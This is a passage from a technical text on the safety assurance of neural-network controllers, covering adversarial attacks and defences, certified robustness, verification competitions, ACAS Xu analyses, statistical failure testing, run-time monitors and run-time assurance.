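A network that ignores every change up to a fixed size merges rows of the context table that the analyst had kept apart. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 4 by 10 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, and each of the three colour values in those pixels differs from the road behind by 0.1. Removing the pedestrian changes 120 values, and the straight-line length of the change is √120 × 0.1, or about 1.1. A network that ignored every change up to a length of 1.5 would give the same answer with and without the pedestrian. Yet a change of length 1.5 spread evenly over the whole picture alters each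 value by only about 1/255, which nobody would notice. No single limit on length can make the network ignore this unnoticeable change and still respond to the pedestrian's removal.

A better distance measure would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. If a measure always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, anyone could classify a new picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest known example. Rotating and shifting the training digits reduced invariance failures, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still had more of them than an ordinary network.

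An analyst can at least describe these failures, because people can see the difference between the two pictures. Test engineers could check for them by adding and removing small pedestrians, or by changing one digit on a speed limit sign. These checks would have to be separate from tests of robust accuracy, which count an unchanged answer from the network as a success.

### Why defences need attacks designed for them

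Some defences stop a particular attack without making the network more robust. Suppose engineers round every pixel value before it reaches the network. A tiny change then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But the inputs that the network misclassifies may be as close to the original as before, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by computing the gradient without it. Yan and Yin call an attack adaptive if the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get around it. A high score against older attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

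Go provides one of the clearest tests. KataGo, the program that lost to the ring strategy, should be relatively easy to protect, because playing Go well normally doesn't conflict with resisting attacks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer created the first defence by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The resulting versions never lost to the original attacker. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained a new program. The convolutional network combines information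 from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings.

| Defence | New attack | Games won by the attacker | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on ring positions | Ring, against the December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions | Larger ring, against the May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
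| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a very small group inside | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long, thin ring | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker with the long, thin ring won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. But training the attackers often took much less computing power than training their opponents. The gift attacker needed 6% as much, and the attacker with the long, thin ring needed less than 5%.

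Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo could easily learn to defend against a fixed attack. In each of nine rounds of training, it soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained on. It then lost to a new variation of the attack, even though people could hardly tell the variations apart and found them all about equally easy to defend against.

Before the defences were added, the analyst had described the danger as "a large ring-shaped group", and that description still fit five of the six new attacks. Training on many examples did not teach KataGo anything as general. The sixth attack needed a new description, which people could also supply. In that attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the capture.

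Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. The main obstacle was the computing power needed to find those attacks, since the attackers in the nine rounds used 18 times as much as the defenders.

### Robust training for driving

Reinforcement learning has its own form of adversarial training, which can be applied to controllers that have to avoid accidents. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a study of collision avoidance for small drones, summarizes a common version in which an attacker may alter the controller's observations within fixed limits, and training alternates between improving the controller and improving the attacker.

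Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* that many such attackers are poorly suited to training a driving controller. An attacker that tries only to lower the controller's total reward may make the journey slow or uncomfortable without causing a crash, because the reward includes comfort and efficiency. An attacker that picks the most harmful change at each moment misses a series of small errors that leads to a crash several seconds later.

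They therefore used reinforcement learning to train the attacker as well, and rewarded it only for collisions. The controller receives the car's own speed and heading, plus the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles, and chooses how hard to accelerate or brake. During training, one constraint limits risky actions when the observations are correct, and another keeps the controller's actions on altered observations close to its actions on the correct ones. The controller's success rate at the driving task was at least 27.9% higher than that of earlier robust methods.

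This result measures whether the car completes its drive, which is closer to what a hazard analyst needs than label accuracy is. The inputs are also much easier to describe than pixels. If the attacker makes the car ahead seem two metres further away, an analyst can record that as a false distance reading and ask what the controller does with it. But the controller gets those readings from other software, and if that software uses a camera network, the errors may still come from patterns in the image that nobody can name. The tests also cover only the attacks the researchers tried, and engineers would need a proof to rule out all the others within a given perturbation limit.

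## What do certified bounds prove about a learned controller?

A certificate is a proof that a network's output stays the same for all inputs within a certain distance, called the certified radius, of a given input. It rules out every attack within that radius. Engineers can obtain certificates by running the network on many noisy copies of the input, or by calculating limits on what each layer can output.

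### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that decides by majority vote. To classify a picture x, a program makes many copies of x, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far an attacker can move x without changing the result of the vote.

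Take a classifier with two answers, "occupied" and "empty", that gives "occupied" for a share p of the noisy copies of a doorway picture. Suppose that an attacker then changes the picture by δ. Of all the classifiers that fit this value of p, the one that does worst after the change has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Its share of "occupied" answers falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

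which is still a majority as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance from a picture to an ordinary network's nearest error. The formula gave only an estimate because they assumed the boundary was flat. For the smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. An attacker could change one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum without changing the vote. A change of length R spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture alters each value by 0.003, or about three quarters of one grey level out of 255.

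Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent answer.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often it gives that answer.
3. From the count, calculate a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this value is above one half, return the answer with the radius that follows from it. Otherwise abstain.

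The certificate therefore has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, we can conclude only that p is at least 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. The best smoothed networks of 2019 gave a correct answer with a radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet photographs, and with a radius of at least 1 for 37%.

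Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula can't be improved if p is all we know about the original classifier. For every change longer than R, there is a classifier with the same p whose vote would change. The certified region is exactly a ball whatever the picture shows, because its shape comes from the noise.

### Limits on what each layer can output

A program that can read a network's weights can produce certificates without random sampling. The easiest case is the doorway model from earlier, which adds up 150,528 pixel values with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker may change each value by at most ε, the score can move by at most 1,505ε, and this limit is exact for a single weighted sum. A passenger with a score of 3 is therefore safe from every change with ε below 0.002, which is about half a grey level.

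Most deep networks put a ReLU after each weighted sum. A ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose a small robot follows a painted line. Its controller has one input x, the robot's distance from the line in metres, which is negative when the robot is to the left. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂,

where y is how sharply the robot turns back. The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

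Interval bounds pass the range of the input through the network one step at a time. Here h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the requirement, because the method allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1 at once, although one of them is always zero.

The remedy is to split the input range at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, then h₂ = 0 and y = x. If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which completes the proof. If the requirement had been y < 0.8, the bound on each half would still have been 1, and running the network at x = 1 would have confirmed the violation. Computer scientists call this procedure branch and bound. They call a method complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

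Verification can take a long time because each ReLU may need to be split into two cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Many actual instances are much easier than the worst case. In the Reluplex experiments, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

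### How far verification programs have come

Since 2020, developers of these programs have compared them in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven entered in July 2026, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The main part of the 2026 competition consisted of 3,373 questions of whether a given network satisfies a given requirement for every input in some region.

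The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound, but its bounds are linear functions instead of plain intervals, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons. It settled 94% of the questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 answers.

One set of 100 questions shows why verification is NP-complete. Each question encodes a logic puzzle, called a 3-SAT problem, as a ReLU network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could verify all networks quickly could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. Four programs solved the whole set, which included puzzles with up to 100 variables.

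The largest network, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, had the same 150,528 inputs as the doorway camera. The winner proved all 18 requirements for it, which covered changes to as few as one pixel and as many as all of them. But the participants vote on which questions count, so 94% is not the share of networks in general use that these programs could verify. For three networks that read traffic signs, the winner found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 requirements, and no program proved any of the other nine.

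The certified accuracy of a network is the share of test pictures for which it gives the right answer and a program can prove that no change within the budget alters it. Ladner and colleagues report these figures for networks that engineers had trained specifically to be easy to certify:

| Pictures | Budget (greatest change to any value) | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
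|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At a budget of 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 network is 75.3% accurate under the standard attacks, more than twice the certified figure. Only a few of the certified network's failures are undecided cases. Most of the gap arises because training for certification lowers accuracy so much that the network classifies only 57.2% of ordinary pictures correctly.

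A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produces it. The competition's organizers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. They penalized one answer from the winner and 94 from NeuralSAT, which still came fourth. Rounding is another source of error, because many programs reason about exact numbers while the network runs on rounded ones. For an input very close to the decision boundary, the network can therefore give different answers on different computers. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

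### A collision-avoidance controller with five inputs

Verification works best when a network's inputs already have names. ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version stored its decisions in a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which together take up less than three megabytes. The system selects a network based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The output is one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

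Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements for these networks. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. For one network, they proved that the advice is a strong right turn if the other aircraft is close and approaching from the left. They also found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table. Reluplex took 110 hours to prove one requirement for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 combinations of network and requirement, with a limit of about two minutes for each, proving 139 and refuting 47.

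Each of these proofs covers a whole row of a context table. "Close and approaching from the left" is a range of values for the network's inputs, and the proof applies to every value in that range, including any an attacker might choose. The row therefore can't be mixed with respect to the proven requirement. The proof assumes that the five readings are correct. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network may give advice that is right for a different row.

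Correct advice at each moment doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how they move and how the advice changes from second to second. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the closed loop of networks and aircraft. They made the favourable assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows the advice immediately, and the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed.

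They first added a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings before the networks receive them. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run the networks on every one it needs. They then divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups and worked backwards from each group, one second at a time, to find the earlier states that could lead to it. If a chain of these states reaches back to a moment when the aircraft are more than 18.5 kilometres apart, the distance at which the system starts to operate, the system has failed to prevent a collision.

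The first such chains appeared within a minute, and the aircraft also collided when Bak and Tran replayed these encounters without the rounding. In one encounter, the drone was already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the system turned it back.

They then looked for conditions under which the system is safe. If the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the version with rounding never lets it collide, under the same assumptions and with a check for collisions once a second. That proof took 32 minutes. It describes safe contexts using only the drone's speed, but the description is not very useful, since 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than airliners normally cruise. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, the original networks failed in at least one encounter.

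Random testing missed a collision that the backward analysis found, involving a drone flying at 882 feet per second. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same height, Bak and Tran found 17 collisions per batch on average. In 100 batches, no collision involved a drone flying faster than 452 feet per second, so an analyst relying on these tests might have concluded that faster drones were safe.

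### A generated picture in place of the camera

A camera-based controller has no such convenient inputs. To prove that a network keeps an aircraft on the runway, a program needs to know which pictures the camera could produce at each position. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that this would mean defining all the combinations of pixels that look like a runway. (Their first author is not the Katz of *Reluplex*.)

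Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a second trained network, a generator. Its four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that stand for other variation, such as which part of the painted line is visible. It outputs a picture, which goes straight into the controller. The generator and the controller together form a network with only those four inputs, which existing programs can verify. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre, whichever pictures the generator produces.

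The problem had to be simplified considerably. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels were reduced to grey ones of 8 by 16, and that a smaller network replaced the original generator. All the training pictures came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200-metre stretch of one runway.

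The guarantee assumes that the generator can produce every picture the camera could take, but the generator will hardly ever reproduce a real picture exactly. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore measured how far each training picture was from the nearest generated one. A small distance suggests that the generator is accurate, but the controller could still fail on a real picture, because that picture could be an adversarial example very close to a generated one.

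In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) applied the approach to a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as verified if the car stops in time from every state in it, for every picture the generator can produce. It counts as falsified if any simulated run from it ends in a crash.

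| Pictures | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, earlier method of Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new method and new generator | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

These cells are rows of a context table with two variables, distance and speed. An analyst drawing up the tightest conservative description would also mark a whole cell as unsafe because of one crash. For the grey pictures, the analysis has produced that description in full. The description isn't very restrictive, because most of the falsified cells would be unsafe under any controller. The simulated car can slow down by at most 7.9 metres per second squared, so no controller could stop it in time from about 32% of the grid.

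The colour version used a new kind of generator with additional inputs that represent physical conditions such as lighting. The proof therefore covers a stated range of conditions that an analyst can read, rather than a range of numbers with no physical meaning. But Akinwande and colleagues trained the generator on simulated frames of 32 by 32 pixels, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee links its images to the camera's. Better perception was also harder to verify. The method verified 10 cells in about ten hours of computing for the network that estimated distances more than twice as accurately as the others, compared with 120 cells for the simplest network.

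### One picture and a whole row

For a full-size camera picture, engineers can currently certify only a ball around that picture. A row of the context table, such as "a person is in the doorway", contains an enormous number of pictures, most of them far apart. If movement and sensor noise change each pixel value by a typical five grey levels between two frames, the frames are 7.6 apart in straight-line distance, so a certificate with a radius of 1.16 for the first doesn't apply to the second.

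The changes that analysts can name are often much larger than the certified ball. If glare brightens a 50-by-50-pixel patch by half the range from black to white, the change has a length of about 43. To certify that radius with 100,000 noisy copies, engineers would need noise with a standard deviation of more than 11 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which would completely obscure the picture.

Programs can verify a network directly against a named change, but so far only for tiny changes. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerned an indoor camera that moves or turns by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In 93 of 100 cases, the best programs proved that the network's answer stays the same, and in six they found counterexamples. The questions allow each pixel to vary separately within the range that the movement produces, so the counterexamples may be pictures that the camera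 would never take. The robot arms that failed after somebody moved the camera faced far larger shifts.

A certificate also proves only that the answer is constant within the radius, and a constant answer can be wrong. Adding the distant pedestrian from the last section changes the picture by a length of about 1.1. If the smoothed classifier answers "road clear" for the empty road with a radius of 1.16, the certificate proves that it will still answer "road clear" when the pedestrian is there, so the controller will miss the pedestrian.

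No classifier that gives two different answers can have its final answer certified for every possible input. There is a boundary between the two answers, and inputs on either side of it can be arbitrarily close together. Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested a version of the requirement that applies to the network's scores instead, in which a small change to any input may change the scores only slightly. They could prove it only for small networks.

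### Certify or abstain

Engineers can turn this limitation into a rule for when to use the network. The controller tries to certify every frame and uses the network's answer only if the certified radius is at least some fixed r. Otherwise it abstains, and something else, such as a second sensor or a fallback controller, has to take over.

Suppose an attacker changes a frame x into x′ by less than r. The controller never sees x, but it can certify x′. If the certificate has a radius of at least r, the ball around x′ contains x, so the network gives the same answer for both. Whenever the controller uses an answer, it is therefore the answer that the network would have given without the attack. The attacker can make the controller abstain but can't change an answer that it uses. (With randomized smoothing, this holds up to the small chance of a wrong certificate.)

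With this rule, the analyst no longer has to describe in words which frames lie close to the network's boundary, which nobody can do. Engineers can instead record when the camera network abstains, measure how often this happens in fog or at night, and write requirements about it, for instance that the car must slow down if the network abstains for half a second. The rule is a computed description, in the sense used earlier, of the frames on which a small change might change the network's output. It does not identify the frames on which the network is wrong, so the frame with the missed pedestrian would pass the test.

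The CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 2/255 classifies 83.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 66.0% are both classified correctly and certified. A controller that abstained whenever an answer had no certificate would therefore discard correct answers on 17.5% of the pictures, even if nobody attacked it. It would also use some wrong answers, since a wrong answer can have a certificate too.

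Speed is another obstacle for randomized smoothing. Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. If the network gave them all the same label, a thousand copies would be enough to certify a radius of 1.2 at σ = 0.5. That would have taken a little over a second, and a car at 15 metres per second would cover more than 15 metres before it had the certificate. Newer hardware shortens the wait, but the network still has to run a thousand times for each frame instead of once.

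Cohen and colleagues also warn that an attacker can cause abstentions by altering a picture until the noisy copies are split almost evenly between two answers. An attack that would have made the car miss a pedestrian may instead make it slow down or hand over control. That is usually less dangerous, but it can still be hazardous on a fast road with traffic close behind.

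## Can a system be kept safe without describing what triggers its failures?

When a camera network abstains because it has no certificate for its answer, nobody has to describe the frames near its decision boundary in words. Engineers can also avoid describing the triggers of failure at all by measuring how often failures occur, rejecting doubtful inputs during operation, or having a simpler controller take over before a wrong action does harm. These methods still need some descriptions, but mostly of things people can observe.

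### Counting failures instead of explaining them

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Simon Burton states what a learned system must achieve as a safety contract. For every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

where M(i) is the system's output, A is a set of assumptions about the surroundings, and G is a guarantee about the output. For an emergency brake, A might be "it is daylight and at least half of the pedestrian is visible", and G might be "the detector misses the pedestrian in no more than five successive frames". Burton notes that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to serve as a guarantee. It has to specify the distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many errors in a row the rest of the system can tolerate.

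Nobody can check the contract for every possible input, so Burton also gives a probabilistic form. Let P(i) be the probability that input i occurs in the operational design domain. The system is acceptably safe if

(sum of P(i) over inputs that satisfy both A and G) ÷ (sum of P(i) over inputs that satisfy A) ≥ AC,

where AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the guarantee holds. The failures may have any cause and follow any pattern, as long as they are rare. This gives up the exact and conservative descriptions of the unsafe inputs and keeps only the probabilistic one. Engineers still have to recognize a failure when it happens, so they need to know what was really in front of the camera in each test.

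Suppose that the highest acceptable failure rate is one in a million. If the true rate were p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the rate is below p, engineers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For p = 10⁻⁶, n is about 3 million trials. If one failure occurs during the tests, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. In commercial aviation, the limit for the most serious failures is one per billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

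The three million trials are better counted as complete approaches to a pedestrian than as camera frames, because successive frames of the same pedestrian are nearly identical and therefore not independent. A camera that records 20 frames a second would collect three million frames in 42 hours, but the car would make far fewer approaches in that time. Retraining also produces a different network, so the old trials no longer directly support an estimate of its failure rate.

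### When the trials stop being representative

The calculation assumes that the trials have the same mixture of conditions as later operation. Suppose a detector fails on one approach in 10 million in clear weather and on 50 in a million in fog. If 1% of the test approaches are in fog, the overall rate is about 0.6 in a million, which is acceptable. If the car then moves to a region where 10% of approaches are in fog, the rate rises to about 5 in a million, although the detector hasn't changed.

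Burton points out that nobody can fully know the distribution P for a system as complex as a self-driving car. In practice, engineers divide the number of failures by the number of test inputs, which treats all test inputs as equally likely. The result is an approximation that depends on how often the tests happened to include the conditions that cause failures. To make the tests more informative, Burton recommends choosing inputs that represent different kinds of situations and adding difficult edge cases.

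This inference fails when an attacker chooses the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell two spheres apart, and it made no errors on 20 million random points. By the formula above, this supports an error rate below about 1.5 in 10 million, but a deliberate search still found errors close to typical points. The worst case may even get worse while the average error rate stays low. In another experiment, they started a simpler network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. The average loss, the measure of error that training reduces, kept falling, but after 1,000 training steps they could find adversarial examples.

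A later experiment gives some reason for optimism about failures that nobody is trying to cause. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used artificial pictures, so it was possible to tell which altered pictures the generating process could have produced. With 66 million training samples, ordinary attacks still succeeded often. Restricting the search to pictures that the process could produce, or adding small changes to the training data, made the attacks more than 90% less effective. The remaining errors were mostly on pictures that people also found harder. If road scenes behaved similarly, enough varied data could make natural failures rare, and most of the remaining failures would require an attacker. But in the experiment this became harder as the number of dimensions grew, and camera images have very many dimensions.

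### Operating conditions from recorded data

Statistical acceptance still requires someone to state the assumptions A. Experts usually write them early in a project, but may not know how all the conditions interact. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* instead derives the assumptions from recordings of the system's operation.

The method treats each recorded state, such as a combination of altitude and speed, as an anchor point. Each anchor gives any new state x an affinity αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The overall affinity is

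α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…(1 − α_N(x)).

If a state has affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two anchors and almost none to the others, its overall affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state belongs to the operational design domain if this value reaches a threshold. Engineers use held-out recordings to set the threshold so that it excludes only a chosen share of normal states, for example 10%.

The researchers tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose intended operating ranges they already knew. More than 99% of the test states the method accepted lay within those ranges, compared with 79% and 74% of all test states. But with the 10% setting, it accepted only 59% and 46% of the states within the ranges, because the recordings contained no examples from large parts of those ranges.

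A program can apply this computed description, but nobody can read the 622,110 anchor points of its vertical part as a requirement. According to the paper, the method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. The domain therefore includes dangerous states that occur in the recordings and omits safe ones that never occur. People still have to choose the variables, and if these are altitude and speed, an altered camera frame has the same description as the original.

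In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) try to keep the derived conditions readable. They start from the hazards of a self-parking car, identify variables such as light, fog, rain and speed, and use decision trees to adjust the limits to simulated runs. Two of their published rules contradict each other. In certain light and visibility, one excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while the other permits speeds above 56.64 km/h as long as the rain isn't too heavy. An engineer can find and correct such a mistake in a list of seven rules, but would have little chance of finding one among half a million anchor points.

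### Three kinds of run-time monitor

Once engineers have stated the operating conditions, a run-time monitor can check them while the system is working. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor:

- **Operational design domain monitors** check whether the system is in the conditions for which engineers designed it, often with the help of other sensors.
- **Out-of-distribution monitors** check whether an input resembles the training data.
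- **Out-of-model-scope monitors** use the network's internal values or its output to look for signs that its answer is wrong.

They tried all three monitors on their runway detector. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude, and the second checked brightness and three other simple properties of the picture. For the third, the out-of-model-scope monitor, they recorded the network's internal values for correct detections in the training data, grouped similar ones, and set upper and lower limits for each group. The monitor rejected a detection if its values fell outside the limits of every group.

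The table gives shares of all 2,212 test pictures, except in the last column, which follows from the published figures.

| Monitors | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
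| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the wrong answers but rejected 41% of all the pictures. Rejecting the same number at random would have left wrong answers on 12.0% of all the pictures, not much more than the monitors' 10.5%. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their classification and conclude that such systems reject too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

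When the researchers added even the lowest level of noise to the pictures, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected almost all of them, including those that the network still handled correctly. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the pictures, and the out-of-model-scope monitor caught fewer than 6% of these errors. Noise that disrupts the network can also disrupt a monitor that depends on the network's internal values.

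A small adversarial change will usually get past the first two monitors. The aircraft's position and attitude come from other sensors, so altering the pixels doesn't affect them. If no pixel value changes by more than 1/255, the average brightness can't either, and an attacker can probably keep the other three properties within their limits. Dario and colleagues therefore class adversarial examples as errors on in-distribution inputs, which only an out-of-model-scope monitor is meant to catch. Their experiment included no attacks.

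### How much can detection add?

An attacker who knows about an out-of-model-scope monitor can search for a change that makes the network err while keeping its internal values within the monitor's limits. Tramèr's theorem shows that a reliable detector can be turned into a slow classifier that resists changes half as large, which is a reason to expect such searches to succeed often.

A similar factor of two appears in the codes that protect digital messages against errors. If a code can detect up to a certain number of errors in a message, it can correct about half as many. The recipient corrects them by choosing the valid message nearest to the one received. In Tramèr's proof, ordinary images take the place of valid messages.

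The converse of the theorem also holds, so a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2 yields a detector that handles changes up to ε. The certify-or-abstain rule approximates such a detector in practice, and results for certified systems fit the theory closely. One classifier had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, and a separately designed detector reached 37% with twice that budget, 8/255.

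The claims for uncertified detectors were much less plausible. According to its published results, one CIFAR-10 detector handled 75% of pictures correctly despite changes of length up to 2.9. This would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at a length of 1.45, where the best at the time had 30%. Another detector supposedly withstood changes of length 8.9 to handwritten digits, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker could therefore replace a 3 with a genuine 5, which a detector would have no basis for rejecting. Most developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector.

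The theorem doesn't apply to stickers, because the usual measure of a sticker's size isn't a mathematical distance, which the proof requires. The theorem also leaves open whether a good detector might take less computation than the classifier derived from it. For tiny changes to the whole picture, though, monitoring is unlikely to achieve much more than robust training does.

A monitor replaces a description in words with a program that estimates whether an input is unsafe. Engineers must still describe the permitted operating conditions, provide examples of normal data and correct answers, and decide what the system should do after a rejection. An aircraft that rejects its runway detector's answer might abandon the landing, but it can't keep abandoning landings indefinitely.

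### Overriding the controller near a dangerous state

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not need to determine why the pilot had failed to pull up. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the rescue to introduce a method that works the same way for a neural network.

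Run-time assurance divides a control system into a primary controller, which can be arbitrarily complex, and a simpler mechanism that engineers can verify. The mechanism receives the system's state and the primary controller's commands. It passes on safe commands and changes or replaces unsafe ones.

Engineers distinguish two sets of states when deciding what is safe. The constraint set contains every state that isn't an accident. The safe set contains the states from which the backup can prevent any future accident. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because no braking can stop it in time.

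Take the car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared. At speed v it needs v²/16 metres to stop, so its margin at distance D from an obstacle is

h = D − v²/16,

and the safe set consists of the states with h ≥ 0. The switching rule is then:

1. Measure the distance and speed.
2. Predict both values at the next check if the learned controller's command goes through.
3. If the predicted margin is at least zero, pass on the command.
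4. Otherwise, apply full braking.

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres from an obstacle, and the learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. At the next check half a second later, the car would be 12.25 metres from the obstacle and moving at 16 metres per second. It would then need 16 metres to stop, so the mechanism brakes now, while the car can still stop in about 14 metres. If the obstacle were 30 metres away, the mechanism would allow the command.

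A filter intervenes earlier and more gently. It chooses the permitted command closest to the learned controller's, and requires the margin to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller:

dh/dt ≥ −kh.

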